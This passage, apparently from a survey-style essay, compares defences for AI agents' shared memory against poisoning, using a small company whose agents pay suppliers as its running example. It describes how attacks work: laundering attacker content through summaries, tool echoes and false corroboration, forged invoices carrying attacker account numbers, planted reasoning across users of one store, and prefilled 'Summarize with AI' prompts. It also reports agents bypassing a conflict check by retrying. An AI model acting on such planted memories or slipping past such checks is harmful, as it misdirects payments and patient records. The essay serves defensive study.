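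The rule for tools covers the inputs to one call at a time. Suppose the Bookkeeper writes the invoice's number into the spreadsheet on Monday, and the Payer looks it up by the supplier's name on Friday. Nothing untrusted goes into Friday's call. TMA-NM trusts output only from tools on an approved list, so the company would have to keep the spreadsheet off that list or make the spreadsheet store its own labels.

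### What Louck proved, and how

Louck modelled the path from writing to retrieval to action in TLA+, a language for describing a system as states and steps, and used a program called TLC to explore every reachable state. The security property is that no untrusted item drives a consequential action without two independent confirmations or a fresh approval from the user. The theorems are about this model:

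- T1: Any defence that decides by content, or by a derivation link that depends on content, is malleable and can reach an insecure state. TLC found an example with three steps, in which an agent stores an untrusted item, paraphrases it and acts on it.
- T2: If the system does not bind authority to origin at the time of writing, it can reach an insecure state. Within the model, this binding is therefore necessary.
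- T3: A defence that binds authority to origin, and raises it only through the two permitted routes, is non-malleable and secure in all 3,270 reachable states.

The model has three memory slots and at most two sessions. To go beyond these limits, Louck wrote an inductive invariant, a condition that includes the security property and that no single step can break. Using the same small model, TLC checked every step from every state satisfying the condition, even states the system could never reach. Louck argues by hand that the same reasoning works for any number of items and sessions, since none of the steps depends on those numbers. The argument looks sound, but a full machine-checked proof for systems of any size remains future work.

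The model's assumptions are probably a bigger limitation than its size. In the model, paraphrasing changes an item's content and derivation link but not its origin field. T3 therefore shows that changes to content and links cannot affect a defence that checks only origin. It does not show that a real system can carry the origin of ten invoices over to a new note, which the second assumption requires.

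TMA-NM has to do this by tracking what went into the note, which itself produces a record of derivation. Lineage and origin therefore differ less than the theorems suggest. The more important difference seems to be whether software records the inputs or a model estimates which of them mattered. Louck partly accepts this, saying that a lineage system with unalterable origin labels would be an instance of TMA-NM and not a competitor.

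### How the defences compared

Louck compared five policies on eight models from six developers, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figures below pool all eight models, and the laundering column averages the three channels.

| Policy | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundering attacks that succeeded | Unconfirmed legitimate actions that ran without asking the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% | 100% |
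| Content scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage tracking | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Labels for one session only | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Origin binding (TMA-NM) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Content scoring did no better against laundering than having no defence. Lineage tracking resisted false corroboration, so its failures came from summaries and tool echoes. All five policies allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. The drawback of TMA-NM, shown in the last column, is that it always asked the user before acting on an outside value that nobody had confirmed.

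These figures are weaker evidence about the rival defences than they seem. Louck wrote each rival as a short fixed rule to represent a class of systems. The content rule let an action through if any supporting item looked harmless, and the lineage rule trusted an item once laundering had removed its link. Such rules were nearly certain to fail whenever a model attempted the harmful action. The figures also come from Louck's own tests.

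A smaller test on three models, in which a real language model judged how malicious each item was, gives better evidence about content scoring. At a setting that let every legitimate action through, 25.9% of laundering attacks still succeeded. The judge stopped all of the attacks only at a setting that also blocked every legitimate action. Content scoring can therefore reduce the risk considerably, but this judge could not reliably tell laundered items from honest ones.

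Louck objects that an attacker can suppress the second model's estimates in MemLineage, so that the item is treated as trusted by default. Ouyang and Hou anticipated this and offer stricter settings, which refuse sensitive actions based on items without parents and count any positive weight. These settings closed the gaps in scripted tests, but refusing items without parents also blocked one of four legitimate tasks, in which the user had saved an instruction directly.

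Louck tested a similar default on three models. The default cut the success rate of self-summary attacks from 78% to 0%, but tool-echo attacks still succeeded 74% of the time. It also blocked every legitimate action whose provenance was inconclusive.

A stronger reply is that MemLineage does not need the second model. Its main tests counted every recorded parent, so a summary could not lose its link just because its wording looked innocent. Louck's 47% does not measure that version. There may still be a weakness, because the software by default treats the most recent retrieval as the set of parents. If the Bookkeeper retrieves an invoice, looks up the payment policy and then writes its note, the invoice could be missing from the note's parents. Counting everything the session has read would be safer but would increase label creep.

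To block fewer legitimate tasks, MemLineage checks each argument of a sensitive action separately, as ClawMMU does. Ouyang and Hou scripted 13 tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted material. None could be completed under a rule that blocked the action whenever anything untrusted was present. Checking each argument allowed nine to be completed and still blocked all 13 of the attacker's values, sometimes by replacing the attacker's value with one from a trusted bill.

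TMA-NM depends on correct labels for the channels. If an attacker takes over a trusted channel, whatever arrives through it gets a trusted label. An honest owner could cause the same error by pasting a supplier's email into the chat, since the text would arrive through the owner's channel.

It is also hard to tell which remembered value the model used in an action. Some of Louck's supporting tests did this by matching text, but Louck notes that an attacker could evade this by disguising the value. A model might also assemble an account number from several fragments in its context, so that no single item would match.

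TMA-NM still worked when the store itself rewrote the items. Louck connected it to Mem0, a widely available memory system that extracts facts from text and merges them. Attacks succeeded in 50% of undefended episodes and in none of the 96 episodes with TMA-NM. The monitor kept its own record of origins outside the text, so rewriting a note did not erase its origin. But Louck's paper covers one agent's memory and explicitly excludes memory shared across agents. In the small company, every message between agents would also have to include the origin, and each agent's monitor would have to rely on the labels it received.

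### Labels that end with the session

*The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studied a shared store. (The title refers to investigators blaming the model for failures that began in memory, which a later section covers.) One agent retrieved policies, a second summarised their requirements, and a third wrote a report for executives. All three used the same vector database, and the system wrote their outputs back to it between sessions. An outside attacker could upload one document, and the attack succeeded if the agents then included customer or patient identifiers in reports that were supposed to omit them.

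Ahad and colleagues compared two ways of keeping an integrity label, testing 22 documents with each of five models, for 110 document-model pairs. FIDES, the information-flow system from the previous section, keeps its labels in the running session. Nine pairs showed no harm in either session, so they are not evidence that FIDES worked. Of the other 101, FIDES blocked the attack in 99 in the first session. In the second session the label was gone, and the attack succeeded in all 101.

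The alternative, which Ahad and colleagues call MP-IFC, stores the label in the database beside the item. The label remained in all 110 pairs, and the defence blocked the attack in 107.

This result shows a missing feature in FIDES rather than a flaw in its rule for combining labels, because FIDES was not built to protect a store between sessions. The repair is also easy, since most vector databases can already store extra fields with an item. Any team whose agents share a store should probably make at least this repair.

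However, the label did not block anything by itself. MP-IFC also ran a text filter that removed certain instructions from items labelled as external. In a separate set of tests, the defence blocked all 24 attacks on financial reports. On health records, it blocked 13 of 15 with two of the models but only 1 of 16 with two others. The label stayed on the item every time, but the influence had already spread to other text in the store, including earlier reports, which led those two models to include patient identifiers.

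Ahad and colleagues also acknowledge that a summary can absorb an external document and then enter the store with an internal label. MP-IFC labels uploaded documents but does not take a join when an agent writes a new item. A permanent label keeps the original invoice marked as external, but the Bookkeeper's note about it can still be labeled internal. A shared store therefore needs both permanent labels and a rule for passing them on to new items.

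### Tracing ancestry through a team

In *MAP-Graph*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a multi-agent system in which derived items inherit labels. The system keeps a graph of agents, sources, memory items and actions. When an agent writes an item from a message, the software links the item to the memories the agent retrieved and the sources the agent could see. Only agents allowed to read all the recorded sources may read the new item. For example, if the Payer combined the salary file with a public calendar, the Planner could read the calendar but not the resulting note.

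MAP-Graph represents integrity as a trust score between 0 and 1, which it computes by multiplying several factors. An untrusted ancestor multiplies the score by 0.25 and a revoked one by 0.15. Each summary also lowers the score slightly, on the theory that summaries lose information. The system ranks items by their similarity to the query times their trust score. A high-risk action needs a score of at least 0.85.

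Repeatedly multiplying a score by numbers below 1 keeps lowering it, whereas joining high with high always gives high, however often agents repeat it. If two successive summaries of the owner's payment policy each take the full deduction, the second can score at most about 0.84, even with perfect sources and the maximum bonus for verified ancestors. The Payer would then have to ask the owner before relying on that summary alone, although nothing untrusted was involved. Retrieving the original policy as well would avoid the problem.

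Wang and colleagues tested the system on 2,700 synthetic tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. On tasks with poisoned memory, none of the attacks led to a forbidden action. In a control version that had the same kinds of labels on each item but did not check the item's ancestors, 36% of attacks did, no better than the 31% for a plain shared database. This is good evidence that labels on individual items are of little use if derived items do not inherit them.

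When Wang and colleagues removed the score, attacks through poisoned memory still never succeeded, though unsafe actions across all tasks rose from 1.5% to 8.6%. When they removed the final check before an action, attacks through poisoned memory succeeded 35% of the time. That check blocks any high-risk action whose supporting items have an untrusted ancestor, whatever their scores, so in this respect it behaves like an ordinary join.

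The main objection to MAP-Graph is that its tests left out the hardest part of tracking origin. The benchmark supplied correct source information, and the software cleared its graph after every task, so no label had to carry over into a new session. Wang and colleagues address this only partly, by presenting the results as evidence from a controlled setting and leaving tests across sessions to future work. Within a task, the software does record the links itself, without asking a model which sources mattered.

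The most practical course for the small company may be to keep important values out of summaries. Ordinary software could copy each account number from its invoice into a separate memory item, with a permanent link to that invoice. The Bookkeeper could then summarise the ten invoices in any way, and the whole summary could stay low. Each account number would also be low, but the owner could see which invoice it came from before phoning the supplier.

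## Labelling a memory by what it may be used for

Under strict integrity, the agent can't use the supplier's account number in a payment because its integrity level is too low, even when the number is a separate item linked to its invoice. But the same item is the best answer if the owner asks what the invoice said. A single integrity level sets how far the agent should trust an item regardless of purpose, while the company needs the account number for only some purposes.

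### Reports and instructions

"The invoice says to pay account X" is a report, while "Pay account X" is an instruction. An accountant would accept the report based on the invoice alone, but would want somebody at the company to authorize the instruction.

Abadi, Burrows and colleagues expressed this distinction in formal logic in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (1992). "A says s" means that principal A has made the statement s. "A controls s" means that if A says s, then s holds, so A is trusted on that statement. The supplier may control "our office has moved" without controlling "pay account X".

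The logic also covers quotation. "The Bookkeeper quoting the supplier says s" means that the Bookkeeper says that the supplier says s. If a summary drops "the supplier says", only the Bookkeeper's word remains. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) describe in *MemoryDojo* how this could happen with an email that misstates where a user wants invoices sent. Once an agent stores the claim as the user's preference, the agent applies it to every later invoice. All five memory systems they tested were susceptible to poisoning.

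In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that a memory's authority depends on what it is used for. A calendar tool can establish that Tuesday afternoon is free, but not that the user wants to book it. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations in which the same claim came either from the user or from a source that could not authorise the later action. They then gave seven models a memory of the claim with its source removed. The models took the action about as often in the unauthorised cases (50.3%) as in the authorised ones (49.4%).

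Naming the source in the memory's text reduced unauthorised actions only to 40.5%. A separate authority label reduced them to 5.8%, while authorised actions rose to 53.9%. With a conservative join over the whole conversation, both rates fell to 5.1% because the models refused almost everything.

This comparison supports labelling each claim by its source rather than labelling a whole conversation. It does not by itself show that the same item needs to be treated differently for different questions.

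### Kind, authority and scope

*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that decides separately for each request whether an item may be used. A language model breaks every input into single-statement claims, and each claim gets labels for its kind, authority and scope.

The kind describes what the claim would bind if the agent adopted it. The idea comes from the philosopher John Searle, who in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* set out to classify what people do by speaking, such as asserting or ordering. SAFE-Mem has five kinds, from weakest to strongest:

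| Kind | What it binds | Example from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Nobody; it records what a source said | The invoice gives account X |
| Attribute | Answers about a person or thing | The supplier's account is Y |
| Preference | Choices made for someone | The owner prefers bank transfers |
| Rule | Every occasion that meets its condition | Pay invoices at the end of the month |
| Permission | What the agent may do, or whom it may believe | The Payer may pay this supplier |

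A claim's authority is the strongest kind of claim that its source may establish. SAFE-Mem sets this by the channel through which each sentence arrived. The owner's messages can establish anything up to a permission, another person in a conversation can establish attributes, and an invoice or web page can establish only a description. The scope records whom the authority covers, so one user's preferences do not apply to another user.

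A claim's effective level is the weaker of its first two labels:

level(c) = min(kind(c), authority(c)).

Suppose a forged invoice contains the sentence "the owner has approved this account". The sentence's kind is permission, but its authority is description, so its level, the minimum of the two, is description. The minimum also limits how the owner's own words may be used. If the owner mentions that a colleague likes paper receipts, the remark has the owner's full authority, but it is only a report. An agent may use it to answer a question about the colleague, but not to decide how the owner wants receipts.

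When a request q arrives, the model decides which kind of claim an answer needs, written u(q), and which party the request concerns, t(q). It reads only the request when it does this. Software then admits an item x to the context only if

level(x) ≥ u(q), and either u(q) = description or t(q) is in scope(x).

The software applies this rule before it ranks items by similarity, so an inadmissible claim cannot get in by matching the request closely.

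The first condition is Biba's strict-integrity read rule with five levels, where the reader's level changes with each request. SAFE-Mem still gives each item one level, and the question determines how high that level must be for the item to be read. This seems better than giving every item a long list of permitted uses, because the owner does not have to foresee those uses when the item enters the store.

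SAFE-Mem labels derived claims by the low-water-mark rule, applied to all the text in the model's context when it extracted them. This would normally cause label creep, but SAFE-Mem separately processes the owner's requests to remember something. If the owner writes "Remember that we pay only in euros. Also, summarise this invoice", the model processes the first sentence without the invoice in its context, so the resulting rule has the owner's authority even though the invoice arrived in the same message.

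### One claim, two questions

Suppose the forged invoice gives account X, and the owner typed account Y for the same supplier last year.

If the owner asks "What did the invoice say?", the answer needs only a description, so the agent may report the claim about account X along with its source.

If the owner asks "Where do we pay this supplier?", the answer is a lasting fact about the supplier, so it needs a claim that is at least an attribute. The claim about account X is below that level and never enters the context. The claim about account Y qualifies, so the agent answers with Y. If the owner had never entered an account, the agent would have to say that it has no account on the owner's authority.

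Li and colleagues prove that an unendorsed claim from an outside document can never be used for a request that needs more than a description. The claim only has the authority of a description, and taking the minimum cannot raise it. This holds whatever the document says and however many copies exist, so an attacker gains nothing by faking corroboration. The proof does rely on correct channel records and on how the model reads the request.

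When the agent calls a tool, the software also checks the call for identifiers, such as account numbers, that were not in the request. It refuses the call if any such identifier appears in the context only in items below the higher of u(q) and attribute. Even if the model misreads "Where do we pay?" as needing only a description, the Payer cannot take account X from memory and send it to the bank.

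The exemption for identifiers in the request is risky for a team. It makes sense when the request comes from the owner, but the Payer gets its requests from the Planner. If the Planner has read account X somewhere and includes it in its message, the check would allow the payment. A team would have to treat messages between agents as derived content rather than as requests from a principal.

### Attacks blocked and memories kept

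Li and colleagues tested SAFE-Mem on MPBench, a benchmark that Dash and colleagues built from user requests paired with documents, emails, web pages and tool outputs. They put all 6,240 cases into one user's memory. They counted an attack as successful if a later answer endorsed or acted on the planted memory, but not if it only reported what a document said. To measure recall, they used 249 explicit requests to remember something and calculated the share for which the agent later gave the right content.

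Each cell gives attack success, then recall, in per cent:

| | GPT-5.6-terra | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 26.7 / 75.9 | 49.8 / 79.5 | 10.9 / 71.5 | 41.1 / 78.3 |
| MemLineage | 24.6 / 72.3 | 45.4 / 81.1 | 8.3 / 67.9 | 37.4 / 76.7 |
| TMA-NM | 2.7 / 9.6 | 2.4 / 9.6 | 0.5 / 2.4 | 1.4 / 2.0 |
| SAFE-Mem | 2.6 / 86.3 | 6.2 / 85.9 | 1.5 / 84.3 | 1.9 / 83.1 |

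TMA-NM, the origin-binding system from the previous section, let through fewer attacks than SAFE-Mem on three of the four models. But it kept only 5 to 24 of the 249 things users had asked for, a recall of 2.0% to 9.6%. Most of those requests reached the agent together with an outside document, and in this test TMA-NM withheld everything derived from outside content.

SAFE-Mem had even higher recall than the system with no defence. Its richer memory, which links claims to people, things and original sentences, does not seem to be the reason, because Qwen3.8-Flash recalled 75.1% with that memory but no admission rule, and 83.1% with the rule.

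Louck had reported no loss of usefulness for TMA-NM because that benchmark measured whether a legitimate action went ahead once trusted sources had confirmed it, not whether users could retrieve what they had told the agent to keep. A system could therefore lose nearly all such memories and still score 100%.

The new test is also somewhat unfair to TMA-NM. Louck allows untrusted memory to appear in ordinary answers if its source is shown, and MPBench scores answers. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second version that was closer to Louck's design and controlled only security-relevant values. On Qwen3.8-Flash, this version recalled 76.3% but let 35.3% of attacks succeed, not much better than no defence. TMA-NM may still protect the company's bank account well, but neither version gives the owner reliable answers from a memory that outsiders can influence.

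SAFE-Mem was much less effective against contamination without an attacker, where a harmless document merely suggested something about the user. Depending on the model, the agent avoided stating the suggestion as fact in only 48% to 51% of these cases, compared with 35% to 46% without a defence.

SAFE-Mem also has drawbacks in ordinary use. On LoCoMo, a test of recall from long conversations, it raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy from 50.2% to 61.3%, but the same memory without the admission rule reached 64.9%. On another test with GPT-4o-mini, overall accuracy rose from 45.2% to 58.2%, but accuracy on questions about the user's preferences fell from 33.3% to 16.7%. That category had only 30 questions, so the drop was five answers.

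### Withholding an item or warning about it

A less strict design would show the model every relevant item and mark the ones it should not rely on. Li and colleagues tried this by retrieving inadmissible claims and marking them as only descriptions. Attack success rose from 2.6% to 6.2% on GPT-5.6-terra and from 6.2% to 19.6% on GPT-4o-mini.

Liu and Ding (2026), in *What to Admit and How to Present*, found a larger gap in a different setting. Their system also judges memories against the current question. For example, a note that the user has held bitcoin since 2013 can inform an answer about how to buy bitcoin, but it does not show that bitcoin would be a good investment now. On questions where a stored claim contradicted the evidence supplied, the model followed the memory 91.7% of the time without a defence. It still did so 82% to 85% of the time when the system kept the memory in the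 context with instructions about its use. With no memory, the rate was zero. The no-memory test also removed useful memories, so it shows that the errors came from memory but not how well selective removal would work.

Labels help a model, but software should enforce them. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) states the underlying principle as "Context informs; grants authorize." In *SudoBench* (2026), source labels raised models' average score on paired authorised and unauthorised requests from 6.2% to 49.6%, which still left about half the pairs wrong. In Zhan and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 mini took 33.1% of the unauthorised actions even when given correct labels.

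### Several users of one store

In the small company, everyone acts for the same owner, so scope makes little difference. It would matter if an accounting firm ran the four agents for two clients from one memory store. One client's rule about payment dates should not bind the other, even though both are legitimate principals and not outside sources.

Li and colleagues tested this case with EHRAgent, an agent that writes code to answer questions about patient records. Its users share one memory. A hostile user asked ordinary-looking questions that planted misleading reasoning, so that when another user asked about one patient, the agent would go to a different patient's record.

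Without a defence, 69.0% of the attacks ended with the agent running code for the wrong patient. None did under SAFE-Mem or TMA-NM. TMA-NM removed 70.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved, while SAFE-Mem removed 2.0%. Giving each user a separate memory would have removed 71.4%. When Li and colleagues switched off the scope check, 44.4% of the attacks succeeded, so the check accounted for most of the reduction. The percentages are consistent with about 30 test questions, and with so few, the true attack success rate under SAFE-Mem could be as high as roughly 10%.

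Under SAFE-Mem, the agent still drafted code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of the victim's questions, so the planted entries had evidently influenced the model. The check at the tool call stopped the code from running because the wrong patient's identifier appeared only in entries that belonged to another user. A question about a record probably counts as a request for a description, and the admission rule allows any user's content for that use. If the agent had given its conclusion as advice to a doctor instead of running code, the check at the tool call would not have applied.

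Because of this openness, scope protects integrity but not confidentiality. If a client asked what was in another client's salary file, SAFE-Mem's rule would allow it because the client would be asking for a description. The accounting firm would need a separate rule for who may read what.

### When the model misreads the request

SAFE-Mem relies on a language model for two of its main judgments: what kind of claim each one is, and what kind each request needs. Mistakes about the kind of an outside claim do little harm, because the claim's authority already limits it to a description. An attacker also gains nothing by disguising an instruction as harmless background. When this was tested on GPT-4o-mini, attack success stayed at 6.2%.

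Mistakes about requests are more dangerous, because a request wrongly classed as needing only a description can draw on any memory in the store. Li and colleagues labelled 150 requests by hand. GPT-5.6-terra agreed with them on whether a request needed a description or something stronger 94.0% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini agreed 85.3% of the time. Among the requests that attackers had targeted to steal credentials, GPT-4o-mini classed 44.1% as needing only a description, while GPT-5.6-terra did so for none of them.

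Liu and Ding found a similar weakness in their own design, which uses a model to judge each memory in light of the question. In a test of finer distinctions, the design blocked only 8% of the memory units that should have been restricted and passed 56% as ordinary context.

Li and colleagues' strongest defence is that an outside attacker cannot write the request. They rewrote every MPBench attack to forge the owner's signature, imitate a request to remember, or evade the check for contradictions, and attack success rose by at most 1.4 points. These rewrites used fixed templates, so the result is weaker evidence about an attacker who keeps adjusting. In a team of agents, the attacker may also have some influence over requests. The Planner writes the Payer's requests after reading other agents' notes, so a misleading note could change "Where do we pay this supplier?" into "Which account is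 on the latest invoice?".

### False facts and persuaded owners

SAFE-Mem controls how much authority a memory has but does not check whether it is true, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. If a web page falsely reports that a supplier has gone out of business, the claim is still a valid answer to a question about what the page said. Dash and colleagues count false statements that contain no command as a separate class of attack. SAFE-Mem held that class to 2.2% on GPT-5.6-terra and 7.3% on GPT-4o-mini, presumably because most of the later requests called for a preference or something stronger. It does not protect an owner who asks for a description and then acts on it. For example, an owner who asks what the invoice said, reads account X in the answer and types it into a payment request has given that account number the owner's authority.

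Owners can also endorse a claim by asking the agent to remember it. SAFE-Mem raises such a claim to the kind that the owner's words ask for, and no higher. When Li and colleagues paired genuine requests to remember with malicious documents, the owner's request never raised the malicious claim. But the owner may point to the document itself. If the owner writes "remember the bank details on this invoice", SAFE-Mem raises those details to an attribute and admits them the next time someone asks where to pay.

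Companies already try to obtain endorsements without the user noticing. Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies over 60 days, many of them behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request that asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. These were attempts, and their success varied between assistants. In SAFE-Mem, though, such a request would arrive through the owner's channel and ask for a permission, the strongest kind. Software could reduce this risk by treating text from a link and text the owner typed as separate channels.

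It could not do the same for an owner who sincerely asks the agent to remember the bank details from a forged invoice. SAFE-Mem verifies that the owner made the request, but nobody has checked the account number against another source.

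## Clark and Wilson's certified procedures when the procedure is a language model

In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney based a model of integrity on common bookkeeping practices, such as checking a new supplier's details before entering them in a company's books. Their paper prompted a workshop that October, which NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes.

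Clark and Wilson argued that businesses often care more about improper changes to data than about disclosure. They also worried about insiders. No user, "even if authorized", may change data in a way that loses or corrupts the company's assets or accounting records, according to Purdue University's slides.

### Valid states and approved steps

The model divides data into constrained data items, which the integrity rules protect, and unconstrained data items, which are everything else. For example, the company's ledger is a constrained data item, while an invoice that has just arrived is unconstrained.

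The model also has two kinds of program. A transformation procedure changes constrained items in an approved way. For example, a program that posts an invoice adds the same amount to the company's purchases and to its debts. An integrity verification procedure checks that constrained items are in a valid state, for instance that total debits equal total credits.

Nine rules connect these parts. People satisfy the certification rules (C1 to C5) by inspecting programs and duties, while software applies the enforcement rules (E1 to E4) whenever someone uses the system.

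| Rule | Requirement | Example from a company's books |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Verification procedures correctly establish that constrained items are valid | A month-end check compares debits with credits |
| C2 | A transformation procedure that starts with valid items leaves them valid, and a security officer lists the items it may change | The posting program always adds equal debits and credits |
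| C3 | The list of who may run which procedure separates duties | The clerk who adds a supplier cannot approve payments to it |
| C4 | Every transformation procedure writes enough to an append-only log to reconstruct what it did | Each posting leaves a numbered entry that nobody can erase |
| C5 | For every possible unconstrained input, a procedure either produces a valid constrained item or rejects the input | The program for entering invoices rejects any without a matching order |
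| E1 | Only certified procedures can change constrained items | Nobody can open the ledger in a text editor |
| E2 | Users may run only the procedures listed for them, on the listed items | A sales clerk cannot run the payroll program |
| E3 | The system authenticates everyone who runs a procedure | The clerk logs in before posting an invoice |
| E4 | Only an authorised certifier may certify a procedure, and the certifier may not run it | The accountant who approves the posting program cannot post invoices |

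Together, the rules support a proof by induction. Suppose the verification procedure finds the ledger valid on Monday. Only certified procedures can change it, and each one turns a valid ledger into another valid ledger. The ledger is therefore still valid on Friday, no matter how many procedures have run in between.

Clark and Wilson's model ties each item to the procedures that may change it, and gives users permission to run procedures rather than to read or write files. It doesn't have the subject and object levels that Biba's model compares. The procedures give the small company a permitted path from a new supplier's invoice to a payment, which it lacked under strict integrity. C5 allows a procedure to turn the invoice into a constrained item, but somebody has to certify that procedure.

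### The nine rules in a shared store

In the company's memory, the constrained items would be the few that agents act on, mainly the payment policy and the approved supplier accounts. Invoices, web pages and most of the agents' notes would be unconstrained.

| Rule | In shared agent memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Software can check an item's form, source and consistency, but not its meaning | Holds with changes |
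| C2 | An expert can certify a short program, but not a model that rewrites items | Fails if a model is the procedure |
| C3 | The owner can give agents different duties, but similar models may make the same mistakes | Holds with changes |
| C4 | The log must keep the model's output as well as its input | Holds with changes |
| C5 | Nobody can check how a model would treat every possible invoice | Fails if a model is the procedure |
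| E1 | The store accepts changes to constrained items only through approved procedures | Holds |
| E2 | The list names an agent, its principal, a procedure and the items | Holds with changes |
| E3 | A credential shows which agent made a request, but not whose text prompted it | Holds with changes |
| E4 | Agents must not save new procedures and then run them | Holds with changes |

The enforcement rules carry over fairly well because they concern the software around the model. But E4 needs attention because some agents turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Such an agent writes a procedure, implicitly approves it and later runs it, a combination that E4 forbids.

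C4 needs a change because rerunning a model may not reproduce what it did. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that task success drifted by up to 2.2 percentage points between runs, even with the setting that should make a model's output most repeatable. A log of only the Bookkeeper's inputs would therefore not be enough to reconstruct its summary.

### Why nobody can certify the Bookkeeper

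C2 and C5 depend on the third assumption, that someone can certify the procedures that raise integrity. An accountant can examine every branch of a short program that compares invoices with orders, because it has only a few, even if the number of possible invoices is unlimited.

The Bookkeeper has no comparable set of branches. It reads free text, and its summary depends on billions of learned parameters. C5 requires a valid result for every text an outsider could send, including texts written to make the Bookkeeper fail.

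Testing can't fill this gap. If the Bookkeeper summarises n randomly chosen invoices without an error, its true error rate p could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), because (1−p)^n is about 0.05 at that rate. To show that it gets fewer than one invoice in 10,000 wrong, the company would need about 30,000 correct summaries in a row. Even that would reveal little about how it handles invoices from attackers, who do not choose them at random.

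A deeper problem is that C2 depends on a definition of "valid". A ledger has one, since debits must equal credits, but it is not clear how to define validity for a paragraph about a supplier's payment terms. Even someone who understood the Bookkeeper's model perfectly would therefore have nothing precise to certify it against.

Certification also applies to one particular program. Purdue University's slides list Steven Lipner's requirements, including one that moving a program from development into production must be controlled. A company that rents a model may not control that move. Li and colleagues ran one set of tests through a service that chooses a model for each request, and its log showed that four different models had answered. They excluded the results.

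Nobody can certify a human clerk for every possible invoice either, and Clark and Wilson did not ask anyone to. They certified the programs and treated the clerk as a user, whose mistakes the programs and the separation of duties should contain. A language model fits the clerk's place in their model much better than the program's.

### What a verification procedure can check

In ordinary bookkeeping, a company can check its records against things outside the computer. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* explains that commercial records model some part of the business, so a company can count its stock and money and compare the counts with the records.

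For a memory item that holds a supplier's account number, software could check three things:

- **Form.** The number has the right length and its check digits are correct.
- **Source.** The item links to a stored invoice, and the same number appears in that invoice.
- **Consistency.** No other active item gives a different account for the same supplier.

These checks would catch many honest mistakes, including a mistyped digit. But a forged invoice from a new "supplier" passes all of them.

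Meaning is harder to check. Suppose an invoice makes payment due in 30 days unless the goods are returned, and the Bookkeeper records only that payment is due in 30 days. The item has the correct form and a real source, and it contradicts nothing in the store, but it omits a condition that could matter. A second model might detect the omission, but C1 would then require somebody to certify that model.

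Even the consistency check depends partly on the first model. MemTX checks for conflicts between records about the same attribute of the same thing. If the Bookkeeper files one number under "bank account" and another under "payment details", a rule like this could miss the conflict.

Software can check some facts but not others. It can confirm with a supplier's bank who holds an account, but it has nothing to count or look up for "this supplier is reliable", so a note like that should probably stay unconstrained.

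### The model proposes and software commits

The main solution is to use a short program, rather than the model, as the transformation procedure. The Bookkeeper proposes a record, and the program decides whether to commit it to the protected store.

MemTX does this with transactions, which databases use to make a group of changes take effect together or not at all. Its principle is that "a memory write is not a belief commit". An agent's new record starts as tentative, and other agents normally cannot see it. When the agent asks to commit, the software makes four checks in order:

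1. **Evidence.** The writer's stated confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source's authority is at least 0.9 on the system's scale.
2. **Validity.** The record must be in date.
3. **Conflict.** If another transaction has committed a rival value since this one began, the new value is stale and fails. Otherwise, the source with more authority wins. A tie between two sources goes to the user.
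4. **Dependencies.** None of the record's known sources may be awaiting withdrawal. (A later section covers how MemTX withdraws items that others have used.)

A separate gate blocks irreversible actions, such as refunds, while certain tentative records are pending. *Cordon* (2026) applies a similar rule to agents' tool calls, committing a transaction only if it is valid, its outside effects are still on hold and its local changes can be undone. In the company, the bank would not receive a payment order until the transaction commits.

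An expert can examine a commit program in ways that are impossible with the Bookkeeper. Li and colleagues used software to explore 5.5 million states of a small MemTX configuration, with four records and three simultaneous transactions, and found no violation of MemTX's main rules. An earlier check had exposed a defect in how MemTX cleaned up after an aborted transaction. These checks cover only small cases, but they come much closer to what C2 requires than any test of a language model does.

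MemTX was also tested with five models on 90 short tasks, 60 containing a trap and 30 legitimate. It completed 76% to 96% of the tasks, depending on the model, and came first on four of the five models. The exception was GPT-5.5, where its 75.6% was statistically tied with another method's 77.8%. In a separate test of 24 refund decisions, MemTX never acted on a wrong value, while the eight other methods did so in 12.5% to 50% of cases.

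The comparison somewhat favors MemTX because its designers wrote the tests around failures it was built to handle and programmed most of the rival systems themselves. The results are good evidence that the commit step works as intended, but they don't show how often companies would need it.

Removing the conflict check lowered MemTX's task success by about 11 percentage points. Removing the evidence check changed no outcome in a scripted replay, so asking writers how confident they were seems to have added little.

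In one group of harder tests, an agent copied private content into a shared summary without declaring its source. MemTX and every other method failed all of these cases with every model, because the commit program had no declared source to inspect. The model was in effect filling in part of its own certificate. Software should record the sources itself, as recommended in the section on origin.

Agents also got around the conflict check by accident, even though each transaction followed the rules. When MemTX rejected a stale value, the agent sometimes tried again in a new transaction. The rival value was now older than the transaction, so MemTX no longer treated the stale value as late and decided by the source's authority instead.

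### PerMIT's seven operations

MemTX can rank sources and find contradictions, but it cannot verify a new supplier's account number. In PerMIT, a person decides at a confirmation gate whether to trust the number. PerMIT's planning model receives opaque references, called "handles", in place of untrusted text, and a quarantined reader searches that text on its behalf.

The planning model can use memory only through seven operations:

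| Operation | What it does | What the planning model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Saves the planning model's own note, which gives no authority to use a sensitive tool | An acknowledgement |
| Recall | Fetches an item | The text if the item is trusted, otherwise a handle |
| Fill | Asks the reader to find something in untrusted memory | A handle, even if the reader found nothing |
| Crystallize | Asks the reader to write a summary, which stays untrusted | A handle |
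| Display | Shows content to the user | An acknowledgement |
| Confirm | Asks someone to accept exact text for one tool | The decision, and access to the text if accepted |
| Evict | Deletes one of the user's items | An acknowledgement |

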